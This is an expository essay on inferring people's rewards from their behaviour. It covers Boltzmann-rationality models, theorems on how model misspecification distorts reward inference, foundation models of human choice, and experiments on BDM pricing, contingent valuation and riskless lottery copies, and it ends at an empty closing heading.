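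Random errors can be informative too. A perfect walker always takes the better of two routes, whether it is worth $1 more or $3 more. A Boltzmann walker takes it more often when the gap is larger, so an observer who knows β can work out the gap. Chan and colleagues proved that in some choices between two actions, perfectly rational behaviour carries no information about which of many possible reward functions is true, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely.

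They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random tasks. Given a long enough record, an observer could learn more about the reward from seven of them, at some strengths, than from perfect rationality, though many other strengths made inference harder. The observer also needs a suitable model of the irrationality, because a wrong one seriously harms inference, but the model need not be exact. For example, one short-sighted walker ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. An observer who thought it discounted the future steeply still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

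### A nearly correct model can still fail

Any model fitted to paid tasks will be slightly wrong, so it matters how much a slight error can distort the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues answered this with two theorems. Both measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π\*‖π̃) = Σ π\*(a) × log[π\*(a) / π̃(a)]

Here π\*(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and π̃(a) is the probability the model assigns to that action. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are always equal, and it grows as the model assigns too little probability to the actions the person actually takes. Both probabilities depend on the situation s and on θ, the numbers that define the reward function. The true value of θ is θ\*, and the inferred value is θ̃.

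The first theorem covers any task with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. Take any model, any record of behaviour and any tolerance ε, however small. There is then a possible person for whom

KL(π\*‖π̃) < ε in every situation and for every reward, but ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² > ½ × (the largest squared distance between any two values of θ)

The inferred reward is therefore about as wrong as it could be, even though the model is almost exactly right. The record is also unsurprising, in the sense that each action in it is the one this person was most likely to take.

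Hong and colleagues illustrate this with someone who picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more if θ is near 1, and low numbers earn more if θ is near 0. The observer sees the person pick 1 and concludes that θ is near 1. But when θ is almost exactly 0, this person is a billion times more likely than the model expects to pick a number in a tiny interval next to 1, so their picking 1 is a sign that θ is near 0. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly affects their overall behaviour. With a width of one trillionth, they would pick a number in it less than once in a thousand tries.

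Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this person is contrived, because the quirk occurs exactly where the observer happened to look. But the example reveals a gap in any test that uses paid rewards. The person departs from the model for only one reward function or a narrow range of them, so the model would pass every test perfectly if the experimenters never paid according to one of those.

### When a small model error means a small reward error

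The second theorem is more encouraging:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\*‖π̃)]

The expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model. This average is over the situations the person actually encounters, with the true reward θ\*.

The constant c comes from the theorem's condition, strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least c. It can therefore have only one peak, so each action is evidence for one region of possible rewards.

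For a long record, the proof takes three steps. Let L(θ) be the model's loss on the behaviour if the reward is θ.

- The inferred reward θ̃ is the one that makes L smallest. Because the curve bends by at least c, L(θ\*) is larger than L(θ̃) by at least (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖².
- No model can predict the behaviour better than the person's true policy does. L(θ\*) exceeds that best possible score by exactly the KL divergence, so it can't exceed L(θ̃) by more than that.
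- Therefore (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² is at most the KL divergence, which is the theorem.

This argument needs the condition to hold only for the model, though Hong and colleagues state it for the person as well. That helps because researchers can check their own model. But a model that closely matches a person who violates the condition will probably violate it too. In the navigation problem that Hong and colleagues use as a counterexample, the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and a sensible person goes up only when θ is below 4 or above 6. If they go up, θ could be in either range, and a small error in the model could move the inferred θ from one range to the other.

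Even when the condition holds, c can be very small. Suppose we use paid tests to estimate someone's β as 1.1 per dollar when it is really 1. If one option is worth $1 more than another, the person picks it 73.1 per cent of the time, while the model predicts 75.0 per cent. From the person's choices, we would infer a difference of 91 cents, an error of 9 cents. If the option is worth $5 more, the person picks it 99.3 per cent of the time and the model predicts 99.6 per cent. The model looks more accurate in this case because the KL divergence is lower, at 0.0007 instead of 0.0010, but we would infer a difference of $4.55, an error of 45 cents.

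The term c in the theorem accounts for this. It is about 0.23 if differences can't exceed $1 and about 0.005 if they can reach $5, so the error is at most 9.2 cents in the first case and 54 cents in the second. When mistakes are rare, a model has to predict their rate very precisely.

The main difficulty for a model fitted on paid tasks is the right-hand side of the theorem. It refers to how well the model describes a person pursuing the unknown reward, in the situations that reward leads them into. Paid tests measure the same quantity for other rewards and situations. If the model is equally accurate in both cases, the theorem limits the damage its errors can do. But equal accuracy is an assumption about people that the theorem does not justify.

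### Testing the theorems

Hong and colleagues checked the relationship with simulated walkers who either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In all three grids, a small error in the model of the walker went with a small error in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander for simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning the game.

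These tests are more reassuring than the mathematics alone. For a walker who misjudges the chance of slipping, Hong and colleagues proved a limit on the KL divergence of

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − discount factor)² × (error in the transition probabilities)

Their grids have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, so the multiplier is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the probabilities gives a limit of 750, which is far too large to be useful. The simulated errors were small for reasons that the bound doesn't account for.

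The Lunar Lander test used its ten human players only indirectly. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players' moves, then treated the network's behavior as the true human behavior. They built the observer's model by mixing this network with a near-perfect pilot in varying proportions, so at one end of the range the model was correct by construction. The inferred landing site became steadily more accurate as the model got closer to the network, which shows that a bias taken from real people need not behave like the contrived quirk. The test doesn't show that a model fitted to people in one game would work in another.

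### Fitting a single number to real people

In studies of people, researchers have mostly fitted one or two parameters instead of a whole planner. Schwarzer and colleagues list several studies that used human behaviour in tasks with known rewards to estimate β or people's mistaken beliefs about what their actions do.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimated β separately for each type of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons, instead of using a default value. This made the learned rewards more accurate in simulations and in a study with real users. It helped even when systematic biases made behaviour very different from what the Boltzmann model predicts.

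The study found that overestimating β can be especially harmful. Suppose an observer sees someone take the detour once and wants to know whether it pays $1 more or $1 less than the straight route. With a β of 1 per dollar, that choice favours "more" by odds of 2.7 to 1. If the observer wrongly assumes a β of 10, the odds become 22,000 to 1, so if the person took the detour by mistake, the observer would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

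Paid tasks can also show whether the Boltzmann model is good enough for a given purpose. Schwarzer and colleagues cite Skalse and Abate's result that, with unlimited data, assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator's most frequent actions are the optimal ones. An experimenter who has set the reward can count how often people's most frequent actions are optimal. Someone who errs at random will usually meet this condition, but a short-sighted person who regularly stops at the small reward will not, and no choice of β will correct for that.

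### Models trained on many experiments

Pooling data from many people is one way to get enough for a richer model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They turned each session into a written transcript with the instructions, options, choices and any feedback, and called the collection Psych-101. They then trained a large language model on it to predict the next choice, and called the trained model Centaur.

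Centaur typically gave 64 per cent probability to each choice made by people whose data it had not seen, compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. It also predicted choices in some new experiments, including one with three slot machines after it had been trained on similar tasks with two.

Psych-101 includes tasks other than choices for points or money, such as memory tests. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data closer to an induced-value experiment. They paid 591 people £5 plus a bonus that depended on performance, and gave each person several tasks from a set of 12. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. It outperformed Centaur, and the gain depended on using that person's own choices rather than someone else's. So some individual tendencies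 carry over from task to task, as they must if a fitted model is to be reused.

Both teams used their models to predict choices, not to infer a reward. The other studies of such models described below also predict choices, and no one appears to have published an attempt to recover rewards with Centaur.

In principle, a researcher could simply write several versions of a transcript, each with the payoffs that one candidate reward function implies, and use the model to calculate the probability of the person's choices in each version. Bayes' rule would then give the probability of each candidate. This would work only if the model's predictions change in the right way when the payoffs change. A model that mostly extrapolates from earlier choices would assign the person's choices about the same probability under every candidate, however well it predicted them.

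The evidence is mixed on whether models of human choice use the content of the task. Earlier studies reported that Centaur keeps most of its accuracy without the instructions, or with only the history of choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and replaced the content of the options and the feedback with placeholders. This eliminated 76 per cent of what the models had learned, so they do use that content. But the test did not check whether the models respond correctly to different payoffs.

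Oh and Gobet also found that models' success on familiar experiments was a poor guide to their success on new ones. Eight of their models were almost indistinguishable on Psych-101, with typical probabilities of 58 to 60 per cent, but ranged from 36 to 45 per cent on 18 experiments from outside it. Only three of the 14 models predicted the outside experiments better than the best language model with no training on human choices. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for the much larger Centaur, which predicted people's responses in unfamiliar tasks more accurately than the model it was built from.

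Predicting the next choice is also easier than producing a whole sequence. In 2025, Binz and colleagues let Centaur play through three tasks by itself, and its behaviour resembled people's. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in a task where the rewards switch, Centaur was much worse at generating its own choices than at predicting a simulated learner's. It did predict the learner's choices better than the language model it was built from. In a card-sorting test with a changing rule, Centaur made many more errors than people do, such as sticking to the old rule.

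People's errors also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for handling human error in reward inference assume a fixed policy. In one of Asano and colleagues' paid tasks, a choice between two slot machines, the average loss compared with the best choice fell from 1.31 to 0.90 points over ten rounds. A model of people's errors in the first round would overestimate their errors in the tenth.

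Training a model only to predict choices also doesn't require it to separate mistakes from values. In one task in *Cross-Centaur*, people divided money between themselves and someone else. Their answers fell into two clusters, one generous and one self-interested, under the same payment rule. A researcher who treated the participant's own payment as the whole reward would record the generous people as making expensive mistakes. Reusing that model of their errors elsewhere would then correct for their generosity as if it were a flaw in their planning.

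## A card worth two dollars: when a standard method misreads a known value

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and treat an error as a value. Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) method, introduced in 1964, to measure what something is worth to a person. In theory, it gives people a reason to state that value exactly. But when two economists tried it with a card that anyone could exchange for $2, most people stated a different amount.

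### Why the true value is the best answer

The owner of an object states the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the owner sells the object for the amount of the offer rather than the stated price. If the offer is lower, they keep the object.

Suppose the object is a card worth $2, and the offer is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $4. A seller who states $2 sells the card when the offer is above $2 and keeps it when the offer is below $2, so they always end up with whichever is worth more, the card or the offer.

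Stating $3 gives the same result as stating $2 unless the offer falls between $2 and $3. If the offer is $2.60, the seller keeps a $2 card and misses out on 60 cents. Stating $1 changes the result only if the offer falls between $1 and $2. If the offer is $1.40, the seller gives up a $2 card for $1.40 and loses 60 cents. No offer makes either price better than $2, so the true value is the best answer whatever the seller thinks about risk or which offers are likely.

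Stating $2 is only slightly better than stating a nearby price, however. A seller who states $3 refuses an offer between $2 and $3 a quarter of the time and forgoes an average of 50 cents each time, so the mistake costs 12.5 cents on average. Stating $2.20 costs half a cent on average. In general, stating a price b costs an average of (b − 2)² / 2X, where X is the highest possible offer.

### Cason and Plott's experiment

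In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (2012; final version 2014), Cason and Plott gave such cards to students in introductory classes. The students wrote a price on the front, then turned the card over and removed a piece of tape to see the offer. Only 16.7 per cent stated a price within 5 cents of $2. When they repeated the task, 31.1 per cent did. The card was worth $2 both times, so the improvement suggests that many of the first answers were mistakes.

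The students' errors around $2 were partly systematic. After uncovering the offer, students wrote down how much they expected to receive, and some wrote the price they had stated. Cason and Plott concluded that these students had mistaken the task for a first-price auction, in which a successful seller receives the price they asked for.

In a first-price auction, asking $2 for a $2 card is pointless, because selling it earns nothing extra. A higher price earns more but is less likely to lead to a sale. The seller's average earnings are

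2 × b/X + b × (1 − b/X)

where b/X is the chance that the offer is too low and the seller keeps the card. This is largest when b = (2 + X)/2, halfway between the card's value and the highest possible offer. If offers go up to $4, the best price is $3. If they go up to $6, it is $4. A seller who misreads the rules in this way, and who then plans perfectly, will therefore raise their price when the range of offers widens, although the card is still worth $2.

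Cason and Plott fitted a statistical model in which each choice was based on either the real rules or the misreading. They estimated the probability of the misreading at about 65 per cent. Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) reanalysed the same data in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* and found that this estimate hardly changed when they assumed that the students disliked risk.

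### The same answers without the two dollars

Suppose an observer doesn't know what the card is worth and sees a seller ask $3 when offers go up to $4, and $4 when they go up to $6. If the observer assumes the seller understands the BDM rules, the card seems to become more valuable as the range widens. The seller's preference then appears to depend on framing, meaning features of the question that should not matter.

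Economists have drawn this conclusion about ordinary goods. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* (2022) describes growing evidence that what people say they would pay depends on the range of prices in the task, which the literature attributes to preferences that change with context. Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher (2013), in *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism*, found the same dependence and thought misunderstanding was unlikely to be the cause. They may be right about consumer goods, since someone unsure what a product is worth might reasonably take the price range as a hint, but this explanation doesn't apply to a card that people know is worth $2.

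An observer who assumed the first-price misreading would calculate the value as 2b − X. This gives 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 in the first case and 2 × 4 − 6 = 2 in the second, so a constant value of $2 fits both answers exactly. A value that rises with the range fits them equally well, and an observer could rule it out only by knowing what the card is worth.

The misreading would also make sellers ask too much and buyers offer too little, producing a gap like the well-known one between selling and buying prices for mugs. But *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reports such a gap even among people who showed no misunderstanding.

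### Does one misunderstanding explain the errors?

If people state the wrong price because they think they are in a first-price auction, they should do well in a real one. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. They broadly replicated the original result, with even fewer correct answers. On the first try, 7.9 per cent of people came within 5 cents of $2, and on the second, 13.5 per cent did. But the misreading that explained behaviour under the BDM rules could not explain what people did in closely related tasks, including the first-price auction.

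When Bull and colleagues presented the two tasks side by side and warned people that they were different, people still treated them as the same. So people were confused about the rules, but they played the auction worse than they would have if they had only mistaken one set of rules for the other.

Drichoutis and Nayga tried to make the confusion worse. They gave 269 students in Athens a card worth €5, with offers of up to €8. About half the students faced the BDM rules and the rest a real first-price auction, in which the best price for a risk-neutral seller is €6.50. While choosing a price, each student had to remember either one letter or six. If people replace a hard task with an easier one, remembering six letters should have pushed prices under the BDM rules from €5 towards €6.50.

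At first it seemed to. The share of BDM prices close to €5 fell from 15 to 5 per cent, while the share close to €6.50 rose from 2 to 11 per cent. But when Drichoutis and Nayga fitted a Boltzmann model of the real rules, β fell from 1.2 per euro with one letter to 0.06 with six, which was not significantly different from zero. They concluded that the longer string had made people choose almost at random.

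Their comparison of models is weak evidence because the data barely favoured either one. Over 272 choices, the log-likelihood was −1,011.6 for the model with the real rules and −1,012.4 for the model with the misreading. The students' written answers are more persuasive. On 113 occasions, a student under the BDM rules thought they had sold the card and wrote down what they expected to receive. Students correctly named the offer 96 times and named their own stated price only 8 times. However, they answered after choosing a price and may have understood the rules better by then.

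### Errors that survive an explanation

Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, explained the rules more thoroughly. They gave 2,575 people online several worked examples and a quiz, then asked them to price cards worth $1 and $3 with offers of up to $4, $5 or $6. Only 15.5 per cent of the prices were exactly right, and 31 per cent were within a tenth of the card's value. It made no detectable difference whether people were certain to receive their earnings, had a small chance of receiving them or were playing for imaginary money.

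The table shows the average prices implied by the regression for people who were certain to be paid for one of their six answers. The last two columns show what we would expect if everyone had misread the task as a first-price auction and planned perfectly, or if everyone had picked a price at random.

| Card's value | Highest offer | Average price stated | All misreading | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
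| $1 | $4 | $1.48 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| $1 | $6 | $1.90 | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| $3 | $4 | $2.71 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| $3 | $6 | $3.17 | $4.50 | $3.00 |

Prices rose with the range for both cards. But in the third row people asked for less than the card was worth, which the first-price misreading never leads to. Random answers would produce such low prices, because they average half the highest offer. If some people understood the task and others guessed, the group's prices would be close to most of these figures. So a shift with the range doesn't by itself show that people misread the rules or that their preferences changed.

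Drichoutis and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding caused the errors, because they took care with the instructions. But people who got a quiz question wrong were shown the right answer and had to enter it before they could continue. The quiz therefore ensured that everyone had seen the rules explained, but not that everyone understood them. People can also know exactly how the payment works and still fail to see which price is best.

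In a second experiment, the same researchers put sellers into groups of four. The seller who asked the lowest price sold their card and received the second-lowest price. The cards were worth between $1 and $3, and the best strategy was again to state the true value. People under the BDM rules had asked for 29 cents too much on average, but these sellers asked for 16 cents too little. Someone who trusted both methods would have concluded that similar people valued a dollar differently depending on the method.

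Simplifying the task may not prevent these errors. Brown, Liu and Tsoi, in *Is There a Better Way to Elicit Valuations than the BDM?*, tested methods that have the same best strategy as the BDM but are easier to follow, such as a clock with a falling price. According to Drichoutis and colleagues, people made similar errors in all of them. The cause is still unsettled. In *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan*, Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2026) plan a further trial of how design features, such as the range of offers and where the card's value falls within it, affect the prices people state.

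### Testing survey questions with money

Governments sometimes need to value things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers ask people what they would pay for them. The answers feed into cost-benefit analyses and lawsuits over environmental damage, but nobody knows the true values.

In *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*, Vossler and McKee (2006) gave each of 264 students a card showing a personal value in money. Each group then voted on whether everyone in it should pay a cost and receive the value on their own card. To earn the most, a student should vote yes when their value exceeds the cost.

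The students answered several types of questions used in such surveys. The table shows how many students made at least one error, counting first all errors and then only those where the price and the value differed by more than $1.

| Question | Any error | Gap of more than $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no at one price | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| Yes or no at one price, then "how certain are you?" | 13.3% | 9.4% |
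| Yes or no at each of ten prices | 44.7% | 18.7% |
| Circle the highest price you would pay | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| "Definitely yes" to "definitely no" at each of ten prices (two versions) | 75.9% and 80.5% | 46.1% and 49.6% |

A list of ten prices gives people more chances to make a mistake than a single price, so the first column overstates the advantage of the simplest question. Comparing the third and fourth rows is more informative because both questions used the same ten prices and a version of the BDM rules, in which a die roll set the cost and the student's answer became a vote at that cost. In both, the best answer was to accept every price below one's value and no others.

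When students answered yes or no to each price, their errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so as a group their stated values did not differ significantly from the true ones. When they instead circled the highest price they would pay, students who knew their exact value tended to state too little. Vossler and McKee suggest that they were trying to be strategic or found the question unfamiliar. Understating their value could only lose them money in this experiment, though it is a sensible way to start haggling.

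About half the students knew only a $2-wide range from which the researchers would later draw their value. They made more errors with the lists of prices, but the increase disappeared when Vossler and McKee counted only the larger errors, so caution about risk may explain some of it. Even among students who knew their exact value, more than half chose "probably" or "not sure" at least once in one version of the question that allowed degrees of certainty. In a real survey, researchers might mistake such doubt about the question for doubt about the river.

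Half the groups voted with real money and half with imaginary money, and Vossler and McKee found no significant difference for any question. Some comparisons had only about 30 students on each side, so they could have missed a moderate effect. In surveys about real goods, people often promise to pay more than they would. Vossler and McKee suggest that this problem may arise when people work out what the good is worth to them, a step that the value card removes. Their experiment therefore tests how accurately people report a value they already have.

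### Why noise does not represent a misunderstanding

The students who misread Cason and Plott's card wanted money and knew that the card was worth $2, but they misunderstood what they would be paid for selling it. In Vernon Smith's terms, the payment was not fully salient, because they did not understand the payment rule. An IRL method that assumes they understood it will model a different problem from the one they were solving.

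The usual allowance for human error, the noise parameter β, does not cover this. Under the real BDM rules, the Boltzmann model gives a price b a probability of

P(b) ∝ exp(−β × (b − v)² / 2X)

where v is what the card is worth to the seller. This is a bell curve with its peak at v, cut off at zero and at X. Lowering β makes the curve wider but leaves the peak where it is. The first-price misreading moves the peak to (v + X)/2.

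Suppose offers go up to $4 and a group of sellers all misread the rules and state prices very close to $3. An observer who doesn't know the card's value and estimates v and β together will conclude that the card is worth $3 to the sellers. Because their answers are consistent, the observer will also estimate a high β and treat the sellers as careful, with choices that are good evidence of what they want. More sellers of the same kind would make the observer more confident.

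Fixing v at the card's known value of $2 prevents that error but can cause another. The best-fitting β is then about 2 per dollar, and the model predicts the sellers' prices hardly better than guessing would. An observer who used this β for other tasks would be mistaking the sellers' misunderstanding of this one for general carelessness. He would expect them to take the smaller of two sums $1 apart about 11 per cent of the time, even though they understand that choice perfectly.

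The same thing can happen on the six squares. Suppose mud deducts 3 points, so the detour is the better route. A walker who wrongly believes the top row is closed will go straight through the mud every time. An observer who assumes the walker knows which squares are open will conclude that the walker hardly minds mud. No value of β will correct this, because the walker's behaviour isn't noisy.

A better approach is to include the misunderstanding as a second model of the task and estimate how often people follow each, as Cason and Plott did. The estimate can depend heavily on other assumptions, even when the value is known. When Drichoutis and Nayga fitted such a mixture to the students who were remembering six letters, they attributed almost every choice to the first-price misreading if they assumed that students were neutral about risk, and almost none if they allowed for the students'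 estimated dislike of risk. The approach also works only for misunderstandings the researcher has thought of, and the results of Bull and colleagues suggest that there are others besides the first-price misreading.

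## Lotteries and riskless copies: telling a taste for risk from a mistake

Suppose someone says that a 10 per cent chance of winning $25 is worth $5 to them, twice its average payoff of $2.50. They may enjoy long shots enough to pay extra for one, or they may have misjudged the gamble. Cason and Plott knew that their students were making mistakes because the card was worth exactly $2 to everybody, but the value of a gamble depends on each person's taste for risk.

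Experimenters paid people in lottery tickets to try to remove the effect of their tastes for risk while keeping the risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, instead removed the risk and kept almost everything else the same.

### A hundred boxes

Participants saw each gamble as a set of 100 boxes. For the 10 per cent chance of $25, ten boxes held $25 and ninety held nothing. In the lottery, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the riskless copy, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the experimenter opened all the boxes and paid the total divided by 100. The copy always pays $2.50, so anyone who prefers more money to less is making a mistake if they value it at any other amount, whatever they think of risk.

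Oprea measured values with price lists. On each row, the participant chose between the boxes and a sure amount, which rose by $1 from one row to the next. The row where they switched to the sure amount showed roughly what the boxes were worth to them. The main experiment had 184 people, recruited online, and further versions brought the total to 673. Each person in the main experiment valued 12 lotteries and their 12 copies, and either set could come first. They received $6 and had a one in five chance of also receiving the result of one of their choices.

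Eight of the lotteries tested the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. This pattern is central to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. With losses the pattern reverses, so they pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss but gamble to avoid a likely one. The usual explanation is probability weighting, in which people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. For example, someone who values a 10 per cent chance of $25 at $5 acts as if the chance were 20 per cent.

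The fourfold pattern also appeared in the copies, which have no probabilities to weight, and was on average 97 per cent as strong as in the lotteries. In every task, the median difference between a person's answers to the lottery and to its copy was zero.

Two other tasks measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Many people refuse an even chance of winning $14 or losing $10. The copy of this gamble pays $2 for certain, so anyone who refuses it gives up $2. People often turned down such copies, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong in them as in the lotteries.

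People who made large errors with the copies also tended to value the lotteries at amounts far from their average payoff. The correlation was 0.68 for the size of these deviations and 0.62 for how far they went in the direction prospect theory predicts. Oprea classified 82 per cent of participants as showing the predicted pattern in the copies. Only 14 per cent showed it in the lotteries alone, which is what everyone would do if the pattern came purely from a taste for risk.

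Making the arithmetic easier by using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Students who played for five times as much money showed a weaker fourfold pattern in both the lotteries and the copies, and it was 82 per cent as strong in the copies. For loss aversion, the figure fell to 54 per cent. When Oprea replaced the price lists with the BDM method, valuations changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk.

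Oprea concluded that the fourfold pattern and loss aversion are largely mistakes people make because working out a gamble's value takes effort. He argued that economists should therefore ignore these patterns when judging what is good for people.

### Did people understand the copies?

Uri Simonsohn, Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and published a critical comment in 2025, which Simonsohn summarised on the blog Data Colada. Participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery just before valuing the lotteries, and four about its copy just before valuing the copies. Three-quarters of participants got at least one question wrong. Among those who made no errors, the median valuation of each copy equalled its true value, while the median valuations of the lotteries still followed prospect theory.

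The critics found other signs of confusion. In Oprea's experiments, 21 per cent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more than a 90 per cent chance. In earlier studies of lotteries, about 3 per cent did.

Careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose three-quarters of a group correctly value the copy at $2.50 and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's average is 0.75 × 2.50 + 0.25 × 12.50 = $5. For a copy worth $22.50, the same group's average is $20. The group seems to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, although nobody in it thinks about chances that way. If the same people are careless with the lotteries, their errors will also create a correlation between the lottery answers and the copy answers.

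In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) pointed out that the critics had both dropped most of the participants and switched from means to medians. When he dropped the same participants but kept the means, the copies still showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, and the correlation between lotteries and copies was about as strong as before. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

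Both calculations can be right, because a minority's errors can shift the mean without moving the median. At least half of the people who made no quiz errors valued the copies correctly, and most of the others erred in the predicted direction. But the direction of their errors is weak evidence of how they think, because someone who answers at random between $0 and $25 will overvalue a $2.50 copy nine times in ten and a $6.25 copy three times in four.

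Oprea accepts that noisy answers could produce the pattern, and counts them among the mental shortcuts he set out to study. He suggests the disagreement may be partly about words. But if this experiment confused people more than earlier ones did, as Simonsohn argues, we can learn little from its noise about the studies that first supported prospect theory.

The two sides also disagree about what the quiz errors mean. If participants thought the copies were lotteries, their answers may have expressed a real taste for risk, even though the copies carried no risk. Oprea replied that the questions were meant to teach the rules. People had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and the error rate for the copies fell by more than half over the questions that tested this confusion. He also found that people with more quiz errors showed a stronger pattern in the lotteries as well as in the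 copies, which carelessness would explain but mistaking copies for lotteries would not.

### Tests with clearer instructions

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested riskless copies with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half. People who always take the higher average payoff will therefore choose the sure amount half the time, and so will people who choose at random. Random answers therefore cannot look like a dislike of risk in these tasks, as they can in the price lists.

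In the copies, the "gamble" also paid a sure amount, but participants had to calculate it. One experiment used Oprea's format, with bags of tickets in place of boxes, and nearly the same quiz. For half of its 1,200 participants, each copy came with a reminder that the task involved no risk. The table shows how often people chose the option that was safe in the lottery version.

| | Lotteries | Copies |
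|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no comprehension check before choosing | 76% | 64% |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format, with the reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's format, people with no quiz errors | 81% | 49% |
| Oprea's format, people with some quiz errors | 75% | 58% |

The reminder nearly eliminated the preference for the safe-looking option in the copies but had almost no effect on choices in the lotteries. People still chose the smaller payment in 27 per cent of the copies, though these mistakes no longer looked much like a dislike of risk.

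The same thing happened with the common ratio effect. Many people prefer $26 for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $30, but prefer an 18 per cent chance of $30 to a 20 per cent chance of $26. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by five, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both. In the first experiment, people chose the smaller prize more often when it was certain, by 17 percentage points in the lotteries and 14 in the copies. In Oprea's format with the reminder, the gap was 10 points in the lotteries and 2 in the copies.

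Bernheim and colleagues also had some participants fill in a table showing what every ticket would pay before they made each choice. In 12 per cent of the riskless tasks, the payments they entered would have made the task risky. People chose the safe-looking option in 71 per cent of those tasks, compared with 53 per cent of the others.

These results weaken both of Oprea's arguments about the quiz. People who made quiz errors were slightly less cautious with the lotteries than people who made none, so carelessness does not explain the caution. They were also more likely to misread the copies later, even though their quiz errors had been corrected.

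But Bernheim and colleagues did not test the fourfold pattern, so their results do not directly explain why someone would pay $5 for a 10 per cent chance of $25. Wu did test it, with simple choices between a sure amount and either a lottery or a copy. According to Data Colada, people took more risk when the chance of winning was low than when it was high, but treated the copies of both kinds of lottery alike. Only about half of them took the 10 per cent lottery, however, which does not suggest a strong taste for long shots. The replications also conflict, because Ferdinand Vieider used simple choices too and, Oprea reports, found almost no difference between lotteries and copies.

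Oprea has shown that when people misvalue a riskless copy, their errors often follow the pattern prospect theory predicts, and that the people who make these errors also value lotteries further from their average payoff. His critics have shown that many of the errors come from people who did not understand the copies, and that people who understood them still treat lotteries differently from the copies.

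That remaining difference may be a taste for risk, but risk can also make a problem harder, and a riskless copy can't reveal mistakes that people make only when there is risk. Oprea cites an experiment by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa in which people bid too much for an object of uncertain value. When the researchers replaced the uncertain value with its average, the rate of overbidding fell by 20 percentage points.

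### Delayed payments

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea used the same idea to study patience. Many people discount hyperbolically, which means they demand a lot of extra money to wait a short time but little more to wait much longer. This may be a real preference for having money now, or a mistake in valuing delayed payments.

Their copies remove the delay. The experimenter reduces a payment by a fixed percentage several times and pays what is left immediately. For example, $100 that loses 4 per cent at each step is worth $96 after one step and about $61 after twelve. Someone who gives too little weight to the number of steps might value these payments at $88 and $70. If the steps were months, these answers would look like great impatience about the first month and much less about the rest, but impatience can't explain them here because the copy pays at once.

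People's answers to such problems resembled their choices about real delays, and the researchers concluded that hyperbolic discounting of money is mainly a mistake. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, stress that this conclusion also rested on evidence besides the copies. People who discounted more hyperbolically were less sure that they had chosen well and less consistent when they repeated the same choices. Making the task more complex increased the effect.

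Bernheim and colleagues question whether low confidence in a choice is a sign of error. In their study of risky choices, the most common reason people gave for low confidence was that they couldn't know what they would receive. Enke and Graeber asked 206 people a follow-up question. In about three-quarters of the cases where this was the main reason, people said that not knowing the outcome made it hard to tell which option was best for them. So low confidence often does reflect difficulty in choosing, but that difficulty doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong choice.

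### Should a machine buy the ticket?

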